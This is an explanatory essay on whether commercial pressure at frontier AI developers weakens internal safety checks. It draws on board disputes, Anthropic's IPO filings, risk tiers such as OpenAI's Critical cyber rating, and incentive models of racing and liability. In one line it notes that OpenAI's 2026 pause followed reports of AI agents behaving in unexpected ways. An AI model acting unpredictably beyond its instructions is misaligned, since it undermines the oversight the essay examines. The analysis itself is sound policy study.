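# Whether commercial and safety stakes rise together at AI developers, and what that does to internal checks

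## The argument and the people who can stop a release

A handful of companies, known in the field as frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The list usually includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. These companies mostly decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to release. They rely on internal checks, meaning boards, committees and safety teams whose job is to stop, delay or restrict a decision on safety grounds. Critics of this self-regulation argue that the checks fail when they matter most, because the decisions that matter most to the public also matter most to revenue, partners and investors.

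The argument contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first, correlated stakes, is that decisions with larger safety stakes tend also to have larger commercial stakes. A decision's safety stakes are the expected harm to people outside the company if it goes wrong, and its commercial stakes are what the company, its partners, its investors and its shareholding staff gain or lose by it. The second claim is that commercial pressure leaves the people who have to decide with a neutralized check, meaning that they keep their formal power but don't use it, or that somebody reverses their decision when they do.

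Commercial and safety stakes can rise together without neutralizing a developer's internal checks. Suppose that in one year a developer updates its chatbot, which brings in perhaps $50 million and adds no new danger, and prepares a flagship model worth $10 billion, which testing shows is very good at breaking into computer networks. Both the commercial and the safety stakes are higher for the flagship. But if the safety committee holds it back for three months, and the chief executive, the investors and the cloud partner tolerate the delay, the check has worked.

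Conversely, a board might give in to commercial pressure on every decision, even trivial ones. Such a board would be useless, but it would not grow weaker as the danger grew. The critics need both claims to conclude that checks are weakest when they matter most.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, and Tasha McCauley. Both had the power to check the company as directors of OpenAI until November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. In May 2024 they published an article in *The Economist* arguing that AI companies must not govern themselves. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes its central sentence: based on their experience, "we believe that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit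 incentives." Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) quotes the same words.

That sentence asserts neutralization, and in a fairly modest form. "Reliably" leaves room for a check that holds some of the time, and the sentence does not claim that the pressure increases with the danger. The support for it is an argument from the best case. If any company could have governed itself, Toner and McCauley wrote, it would have been OpenAI; so if OpenAI failed, nobody should expect better of the rest. The trouble with reasoning from a single company is that it may have failed for reasons of its own. In an interview published the same week, as Hetzner reports, Toner put the dismissal down to years in which Altman withheld information from the board and misled it. A board that lacks information cannot do its work whether or not there is money at stake.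 (Two serving directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, answered in the same magazine that the board was taking "commensurate steps to ensure safety and security", according to Business Insider.)

Toner and McCauley proposed government regulation as the remedy, but cautioned that bad rules could burden small companies and shield large ones from competition. Toner has since put more weight on rivalry. In *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that in the months after ChatGPT appeared, companies such as Google skipped internal safety procedures to get a similar product out quickly. She was speaking from recollection and named no particular procedure. In September 2026, according to WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), she described the frontier developers as locked in a race and asked whether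 the public could trust any of them to weigh risk properly with "a competitor breathing down their neck".

Others start from the nature of the company. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor (2024) makes the broadest argument, that the purpose of a profit-seeking corporation is financial return and does not include human progress. If she is right, checks should be weak everywhere, on small decisions as much as large ones. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* more specifically describes companies shrinking or sidelining safety and security teams to bring products to market.

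In *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a 2024 essay in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert linked commercial pressure to the size of the models. He argued that safety-minded developers were coming to behave like ordinary technology companies because they had to pay for the next generation of models, not because their staff had changed their minds. Each generation costs more, and a developer that needs something like $100 billion must either look normal to traditional investors or belong to a company that already has the money.

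### Why the money comes from outside

A frontier model requires huge numbers of specialized chips running for months in data centers that few companies own. Developers therefore rent computing power from cloud companies, which often become shareholders too. Anthropic is the best-documented case because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts. At the offer price, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Google also competes directly with Anthropic, so the same company can be a developer's supplier, shareholder and competitor.

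According to the same report, Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue over the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. Commitments on that scale make sense only if later models sell. The payments come due whether or not a safety committee has approved the model meant to fund them, which is the mechanism the critics have in mind.

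Some of the figures also count against the argument. Of the $895 billion, about $70 billion fell due within twelve months, and Anthropic held nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale brought in more. Even with wages and other costs on top, the company could hold back a model for some months without running out of money. Doing so would put its growth, market share and share price at risk, which are serious pressures but ones a board can survive.

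### The case that caution pays

Others doubt that profit and caution conflict. In *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, Leung (2019) argued that companies were better placed than governments to solve the collective problems around AI and had the right incentives to do so. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic's founders similarly believed that safety and social benefit go together with commercial success, and that a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales.

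Part of the argument is that much safety work also improves the product, because customers such as banks and hospitals want a model that follows instructions and does not leak their records. A developer with a reputation for carelessness may also lose staff to its rivals. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic that same month. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* adds that safety research needs frontier models, and that sales pay for those models. On the day Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and presented the new capital as a protection. In a message that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reproduces, he wrote that the company would not bend "to either business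 or political pressure" and that a stronger financial position only strengthened its resolve. His promise had not yet been tested at a listed Anthropic.

Anthropic itself limits the case. It calls public benefit and commercial success "often strongly synergistic" when writing about "most of the day-to-day decisions", but gives a different account of extreme events, based on externalities, which are costs that fall on people who took no part in a transaction. Customers can demand a better price or a safer product, but the general public has no contract with the company and can demand neither. The larger the externality, the less Anthropic expects ordinary corporate governance to protect outsiders.

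Anthropic warned investors in its filing for the share sale that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large for it to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Fear of an accident gives shareholders a reason for caution, but only for losses up to everything the company has, because other people bear the rest. So the two camps may agree about a chatbot that gives bad tax advice and still disagree about a model that could help bring down a power grid, which is the kind of model the critics' argument is about.

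### What boards, teams and frameworks can do

The board of directors is the strongest check inside any company because it can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. In an ordinary corporation, however, stockholders elect the directors, and only stockholders can remove or sue them, so the directors answer to the people who would lose money if a release were delayed. Boards often delegate detailed safety work to a committee of a few directors, which reports back to the full board.

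A safety team ranks lower in the company. Its members test models for dangerous abilities, design safeguards and advise on whether a release should go ahead, but they are usually employees, and management sets their budget. OpenAI had promised Leike's team, Superalignment, about a fifth of its computing power. Leike left, saying that management did not intend to provide the resources, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Morris (2024) reports that less than ten days later, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee that would make recommendations to the full board.

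Developers put some of this in writing ahead of time in safety frameworks, their published policies on which model capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, which it uses to assign models to risk tiers such as High and Critical, and Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy. These frameworks are useful because a company commits itself before it knows how much money a particular model will bring in. But the company also writes the policy, judges whether a model has reached a threshold, and can revise the text, which weakens the commitment.

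Two developers went beyond the ordinary corporate form. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a for-profit arm, and the nonprofit's board controlled both. Toner said in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* that the board's purpose was to make sure the mission came before profits and investors' interests. In 2025 OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still formally controls the company, and an agreement with California's attorney general requires decisions on safety and security to come before financial considerations. Zico Kolter, who leads the safety committee, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend the company's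 board meetings as an observer, according to Fortune (2025).

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, so the law lets its directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. Anthropic judged that form insufficient by itself and created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of its board. The trustees hold no equity, take no share of profits, and choose their own successors in consultation with the company, as Anthropic explained when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined them. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports.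 The trustees do not approve releases themselves, but they can exert slower control by replacing directors who approve the wrong ones.

### What would count as evidence

The claim that commercial and safety stakes rise together covers many decisions, so no single launch can settle it. Evidence that the models developers place in their higher risk tiers also bring in the most revenue or move the valuation most would support it. The claim would lose support if danger and profit often occurred separately, as with an ability to design pathogens that almost nobody would pay for, or a very profitable office assistant that poses little risk. A rise in both over the years is weak evidence, because capability, revenue and valuation have all grown since 2022 and any two growing quantities will correlate. Comparing decisions made at about the same time is a better test.

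Strong evidence that commercial pressure neutralizes internal checks would be a case in which someone with the formal power to stop a decision objected on safety grounds, then went silent or was overruled, and records or testimony show that revenue, investors or a partner was the reason. A release that nobody objected to fits a safe model as well as it fits an intimidated board. Evidence against neutralization would be a check that held even though this was expensive for the company and no outsider forced it to comply. The public record is skewed because companies announce their pauses but keep quiet about overruled objections until someone leaves or a court requires disclosure.

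In September 2026 OpenAI delayed its latest model and suspended the model's testing and training over safety concerns. Toner, a critic of the company's management, told WBOI that she thought it was a good decision. The delay counts against the claim that commercial pressure always wins. But it followed a run of reports about AI agents behaving in unexpected ways, and a release can then hurt a company more than a postponement. It also matters whether a chief executive postponed the launch out of his own caution or a board or committee stopped a launch he wanted.

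## What incentive models predict when both stakes grow

Commercial and safety stakes may rise together because both depend on how capable the model is. A system that can find flaws in a bank's software for the bank to fix can also find them for a thief, and one that plans experiments for a drug company has some of the skill needed to develop a pathogen. For example, as AI systems got better at science in 2025, several companies added extra safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*).

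Such safeguards also let a developer weaken the link between commercial and safety stakes. It can block answers to questions about pathogens and still sell the model's other abilities, so the two stakes should be more closely correlated in a model's raw abilities than in the product customers receive. This works less well when the dangerous ability is close to what customers pay for, as with programming and computer security.

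Timing can add to the pressure, because computing bills are largest around the time the strongest model is ready. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029. At full capacity, the SpaceXAI contracts cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion over a three-month delay.

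If a company owes a payment whether or not it releases a model, the payment is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect the decision to release. The payment does matter if the company might be unable to make it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports from the filing that most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while much of its infrastructure cost is fixed, so slower growth could strain its cash and lead to defaults. That danger looked remote in the autumn of 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had taken in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

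### When pressure outgrows resistance

A small model with invented numbers shows what the critics need besides correlation. Let S be the safety stakes of a release. Call everything that helps the people who want to hold it back resistance, and let it equal rS, so that twice the danger gives them twice the support. Call everything that pushes for release pressure, and let it equal cS^a. The numbers r and c set the strength of each side, and the exponent a sets how fast pressure grows with danger. The check holds when resistance is larger than pressure. With r = 2 and c = 1, two different exponents give these results:

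| Safety stakes S | Resistance 2S | Pressure if a = 1.5 | Pressure if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | 27 | 3 |

With a = 1.5, the check holds below S = 4 and fails above it, which is what Toner and McCauley fear. With a = 0.5, it fails only below S = 0.25, on decisions where little could go wrong. Yet in both columns pressure rises whenever danger does, so the stakes correlate perfectly in rank. Correlation alone therefore does not disable a check. Pressure must also grow faster than resistance, which here means that a must be above 1. (At exactly 1, the check holds everywhere or nowhere, depending on whether r or c is larger.)

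The crossing point is at S = (r/c)^(1/(a−1)), so reforms that increase resistance raise it. If a = 1.5 and a company doubles its resistance by giving its safety committee more staff and independence, a crossing point at 4 moves to 16. That helps, but a developer whose models grow more dangerous every year will still reach 16. Reform can remove the problem only by changing how the two sides grow.

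Nobody has measured r, c or a at any developer, and resistance need not grow linearly. If it stops growing at 6, the check fails again above S = 36 even with a = 0.5, because pressure keeps rising. The prediction therefore depends on which real forces make up pressure and resistance, and whether any of them has a ceiling.

### Where the pressure comes from

Investors and suppliers, often the same companies, can withhold money or computing power. Cloud providers supplied $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude company Anthropic nears a trillion-dollar valuation after raising $65 billion*. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately alongside the share sale in November, The Tech Portal reports. A threat to withdraw is much more serious when a developer needs the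 next instalment to finish a model than when it has enough cash for a year. Withdrawing would also cost the supplier money, because it would damage its stake in the developer and lose a very large customer. This pressure depends on how much the developer needs money, and it grows with danger only as long as each more dangerous model also costs more to build.

If a board blocks a release and the valuation falls, staff who hold shares lose money. They can threaten to leave, and a rival will usually hire them the same week. OpenAI's staff made this threat in November 2023. The higher the valuation, the more each of them loses, so this pressure on the board should grow as models become more valuable. A public listing changes the pressure in stages. Anthropic's employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, but the sale's terms kept most earlier shareholders from selling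 the rest for up to 180 days. During those months, a delayed release would hurt people who could not yet sell. Once they can sell and diversify, they have less reason to care about one launch. Staff can also leave because a company is careless, as Leike did, so the threat of departures sometimes supports internal checks.

Fear of a rival affects even people who don't care about money. If a competitor will release an equally dangerous model next month, a company that holds back loses its lead and protects nobody. In September 2026, Dario Amodei argued that slowing the whole industry by "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). But Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI systems take over more of the work of building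 their successors. Yet on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety (message reproduced in Hindustan Times). If Anthropic ever finds that it needs a year and its rivals do not slow down, it's hard to see how it could keep that promise and also refuse to slow down alone.

Many specialists take this race seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, and the experts saw each other's reasons between rounds. Competition between developers or states tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance that competition would lead to catastrophe within five years (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion of losses) at 16.6% if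 organizations carried on as before. Assuming practical countermeasures, their estimate fell below 10% for competition but stayed above 10% for dangerous capabilities. These numbers summarize opinion, a limitation noted in the study, and the experts were judging a whole industry, so the results do not show that competition has led any developer to overrule its safety committee.

Choosing compliant overseers works more slowly than threatening them and leaves fewer traces. A company that expects a hard decision in two years can appoint directors now who are unlikely to object, and then it won't need to threaten anyone when the decision comes. The incentive to do this grows with the value of the future release. Anthropic's trust, whose members have no financial stake, offers some protection. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks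 its members suit general corporate governance better than AI safety. Neither point is evidence that anyone chose the trustees for their compliance. An outsider would find that hard to establish, because a board's agreement with management doesn't reveal whether its members were persuaded or were picked because they would agree.

### What holds a release back

Liability is the most direct form of resistance. Courts can make a developer pay for harm, and damages rise with the harm, roughly in the linear way the model assumes. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has already sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. The allegation is unproven, but if courts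 accept the theory behind it, a developer would be liable for creating a danger as well as for any injuries that follow, and would face the threat of a lawsuit before a disaster happened.

A developer whose reputation is damaged can lose customers, recruits and political goodwill, but in AI some of the damage also falls on its competitors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic as writing that a serious incident involving any frontier developer's model "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry". This shared risk gives developers an interest in one another's caution and a good reason to support common rules. It also weakens each developer's own incentive to be careful, because a careful company pays for its own precautions and may still suffer for a rival's accident.

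A regulator can fine a company or forbid a release outright. The force of a ban isn't limited by how much the company has to lose, but a ban requires a law that authorizes it and officials who can judge a model in time. Where regulators only react to accidents, a developer is restrained by its guess about what they would do afterwards.

Customers can leave faster than any court can act. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on usage, so a bank that stops trusting a model can cut its spending within days. Fixed computing bills make both a loss of trust and a delay more costly. But customers have little reason to leave over a danger to other people until a scandal or a new law makes the product awkward to use.

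### When the harm is larger than the company

Liability and lost trust cannot cost a company more than it is worth. A release with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm to outsiders has an expected cost to society of $50 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced in May 2026 that investors had valued it at $965 billion. Even if the disaster wiped out a company of that size, the 1% chance would cost its owners only $9.65 billion in expectation. If the release were worth $20 billion to the company, the owners would expect to come out more than $10 billion ahead, while society as a whole would expect to lose $30 billion.

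Any release worth between $9.65 billion and $50 billion would likewise be worthwhile for the company but not for society. The gap disappears for smaller harms. A 1% chance of $200 billion in damages is an expected loss of $2 billion for both the company and society, provided that the courts make the company pay in full. The limited-loss problem therefore begins when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. This gives the critics a reason to expect weak restraint on the most dangerous decisions in particular, and the same kind of ceiling made the check fail above S = 36. Insurance would normally help, since an insurer that covered the larger sum would charge for it, but Anthropic has warned investors that it may not find enough cover.

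A rising valuation at first encourages restraint, because a richer company has more to lose. At the share sale's offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and restricted shares, so the same 1% chance of ruin would mean an expected loss of $15 billion for its owners. The value briefly passed $2 trillion when trading opened (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). At that value the expected loss is $20 billion, which is more than the owners would gain from the release. This counts against the idea that higher commercial stakes always weaken restraint.

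But the value of a flagship model probably grows along with the company. In the original example, the release was worth about 2% of the company and carried a 1% chance of destroying it. If the release is still worth 2% when the company reaches $2 trillion, it brings in about $40 billion against an expected loss of $20 billion, so it is still worthwhile for the owners. The expected cost to society is still $50 billion. The owners benefit from a release whenever the gain, as a share of the company's value, exceeds the probability of ruin. Any harm beyond what would destroy the company doesn't affect their calculation.

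The example leaves out two things that could change the answer. First, if customers gain more than $30 billion from the model beyond what they pay for it, the release also passes society's test. Second, directors and staff would have to live with any damage too, and many of them would refuse a 1% chance of $5 trillion of harm whatever it did for the share price. The calculation describes the owners' financial interest, and internal checks exist so that someone can decide against that interest.

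Economists use the term moral hazard for cases where people take more risk because others bear the losses. Saeri and colleagues use the term more broadly for AI. Their experts judged users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and assigned developers and governments the most responsibility for reducing them.

### Racing against rivals

The limited-loss example has only one company, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition among several teams to build the first very powerful AI affects their precautions. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a level of precaution s from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes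 a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, which matters little if µ is 10 and a great deal if µ is 0.5.

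The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team values its own success e more than the rival's. The cut therefore gains the team εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the cut makes its AI more dangerous if it does, for an expected loss of ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, they choose complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

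The paper also solves the cases where each team knows its own capability and where all capabilities are public. Its formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
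| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity both raise the danger, but extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team with no need to cut corners. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if it sees a rival close behind. This is in tension with proposals for more openness about AI development, although the model covers only information about how capable the teams are, not how careful they are. It does not include a rule that makes precautions visible and enforceable, so the result may not apply to one.

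In this model, as in the resistance-and-pressure model, the outcome depends on the relative size of the stakes rather than their absolute size, which makes the model useful for judging the critics' argument. If success, failure and a rival's victory all become a thousand times more important, no team changes its precautions. Precautions depend on how much worse it is to lose the race than to win it, compared with how bad a disaster would be. Higher commercial stakes therefore increase the danger if they make the market winner-takes-all, but leave it unchanged if several companies can still do well.

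Limited loss also affects e, though Armstrong and colleagues did not make this connection. Shareholders lose the same amount whether their company goes bankrupt because a rival won or because its own AI caused a disaster. A developer with huge debts and no second product might therefore behave as though e were close to 1, even without any hostility towards its rivals. A company with plenty of cash and a steady business would survive coming second, so its e would be lower.

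The model treats AI development as a single race with one winner, but real developers release new systems every few months and can learn from accidents that fall short of disaster. It also treats each team as one person with one set of values, so nobody inside the team can object. The model therefore shows why a company might be tempted to cut precautions, but not whether its safety committee would agree.

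### Competition that pays for safety

Rivalry can also have the opposite effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one AI provider sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. The chatbot lowers the agencies' costs but sometimes makes harmful mistakes, such as giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Each agency bears the fines or lost reputation that result from its own chatbot's mistakes.

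The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to give the model. It then bargains with each agency over the access fee. The agencies decide how much safety training to add with their own data, and then how much to sell. Each further batch of safety training data reduces accident costs by less than the one before. The provider's training helps every agency, while an agency's own data helps only that agency but fits its business better.

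In this model, competition generally leads agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from the others. Winning those customers benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole. The size of the effect depends on the assumptions. With five agencies, services halfway along the model's scale of similarity, and a learning curve in which doubling the data halves avoidable accident costs, the formulas imply that the agencies aim for about 53% more safety data than would maximize their joint profit.

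Even so, more competition does not always bring more safety. Each additional agency reduces the others' profits, so they gain less money by avoiding accidents and aim for a lower level of safety. The claim is that competing agencies spend more on safety than the same agencies would if they acted together. The industry's profit is also a low standard to judge them by. If the value that customers get from the services is included, the five agencies in the example fall about 3% short of the best level, even before counting any direct harm that accidents do to customers.

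The result is less encouraging for the provider, which is the position frontier developers are in. A safer model benefits every agency, but the provider collects only the part of that value it can win in bargaining. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, charges a flat fee, and its training data transfers moderately well to the agencies' work. As long as the agencies still add training of their own, the provider gathers a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. If it charges by use, as Anthropic mostly does, it gathers only about 18% of that amount in the five-agency example. The agencies would together pay for more, but they can't because each negotiates with the provider separately.

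Some of this shortfall only shifts work from the provider to the agencies, and the finished product can be just as safe as before, but at a higher cost. The public gets a less safe product when the best plan would have had the provider raise safety above the level the agencies would reach on their own.

Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If the law only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the fee rises to cover it and nothing else changes. Adding new liability raises safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly reduces everyone's profit, and safety spending may fall. A minimum safety standard raises spending or leaves it unchanged, but a standard that is too strict could drive the provider out of the market.

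The model covers mistakes that become rarer with more training data, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. For the mistakes it covers, it supports some companies' claim that caution is good for business.

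## Revenue, valuation and risk ratings compared

Incentive models can explain why commercial and safety stakes might rise together, but checking whether they do requires records of real AI systems and decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic have left enough of a record to attempt that check, and both assign risk tiers to their models. Anthropic's financial figures come from its S-1, the registration document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, and from the amendments it filed in November 2026. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so many of its figures come from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

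### Risk tiers beside the money

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and carry out tasks on its own, as High in biology. In February 2026 it gave the same rating in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Both ratings were precautions, because OpenAI had no firm proof of the dangerous abilities but could not rule them out. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became OpenAI's first model rated Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, with the right tools and access the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

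Anthropic has separate tiers for chemical and biological danger. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 as the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it acknowledged some uncertainty. It had already adopted stricter biological safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did not reach CB-2 either.

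The table puts these ratings beside the nearest financial figures. A dagger (†) marks figures that rest on unnamed sources.

| Date | Model and rating | Revenue | Valuation | Computing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4: stricter biological safeguards | $1.16 billion booked in the first half of 2025 | $180 billion (late 2025) | No figure |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent: High in biology | Run rate about $6 billion in 2024, $21.4 billion† at the end of 2025 | $500 billion† (late 2025) | $1.4 trillion (late 2025) |
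| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex: High in cybersecurity | Run rate $25 billion† | $730 billion before new investment | About $600 billion by 2030† |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra: Critical in cybersecurity | Run rate about $50 billion† | $852 billion (March), $1.25 trillion† (November) | About $600 billion by 2030† (as of February) |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1: CB-1, not CB-2 | Run rate $65 billion† (July) | $965 billion (May) | $895.4 billion |
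| November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2: not CB-2 | $16.96 billion booked in the third quarter | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price | $900.9 billion |

OpenAI's run rates for December 2025 and February 2026 come from one anonymous source, cited in The Business Times' *OpenAI tops US$25 billion in annualised revenue, The Information reports*. Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI forecasts revenue to surpass US$280bil by 2030* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said publicly that the run rate passed $20 billion in 2025, up from roughly $6 billion a year earlier. The article attributes the $1.4 trillion figure to OpenAI and the $600 billion figure to another anonymous source. The valuations for late 2025 come from Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025), and OpenAI's later ones come from Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion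 in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and companies calculate it differently. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the past 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue, as The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains. Press reports in September 2026 put OpenAI's run rate at $70 billion. The Financial Times then found investor documents showing a figure close to $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026).

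The gap has two reported explanations. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) says investors took $40 billion as the August figure and added the 70% growth that OpenAI had told them about. A person familiar with the matter instead told CNBC that the higher figure counted gross revenue from partnerships. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which also relies on an anonymous source, reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, which fits the lower figure better. The disputed $20 billion is almost as large as OpenAI's run rate in February.

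Valuations also depend on what they include. At $78 a share, Anthropic's outstanding shares would have been worth about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The Straits Times reports a target of $1.4 trillion for the same listing. Employees' options and restricted shares presumably account for most of the difference.

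### Anthropic's finances in detail

Anthropic's own figures are firmer, although the latest quarter was unaudited when it filed them. In the second quarter of 2026 it booked $11.56 billion of revenue, more than in its whole history up to the end of 2025 (Kahawatungu, *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, 2026). It made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the next. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company, which attributed the loss to $5.0 billion spent on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

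Mowshowitz quotes the filing's figures for 30 June, when Anthropic had $131.7 billion, made up of $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, so it still had most of what investors had given it. Three months later the total had barely changed, and its debt was only $6.2 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Most of the $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of the year came from accounting rules. Notes that investors could convert into shares rose in value with Anthropic's valuation, and the rules treat that rise as a loss.

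The computing commitments are harder to assess. CNN Chile reports that about $447.5 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due by the end of 2030. Only about $70 billion of that is due in the first twelve months, so later payments average about $116 billion a year through 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion. The company needs to grow a great deal to meet the later payments, and a board that wanted to slow down for a year or more would have to take that into account.

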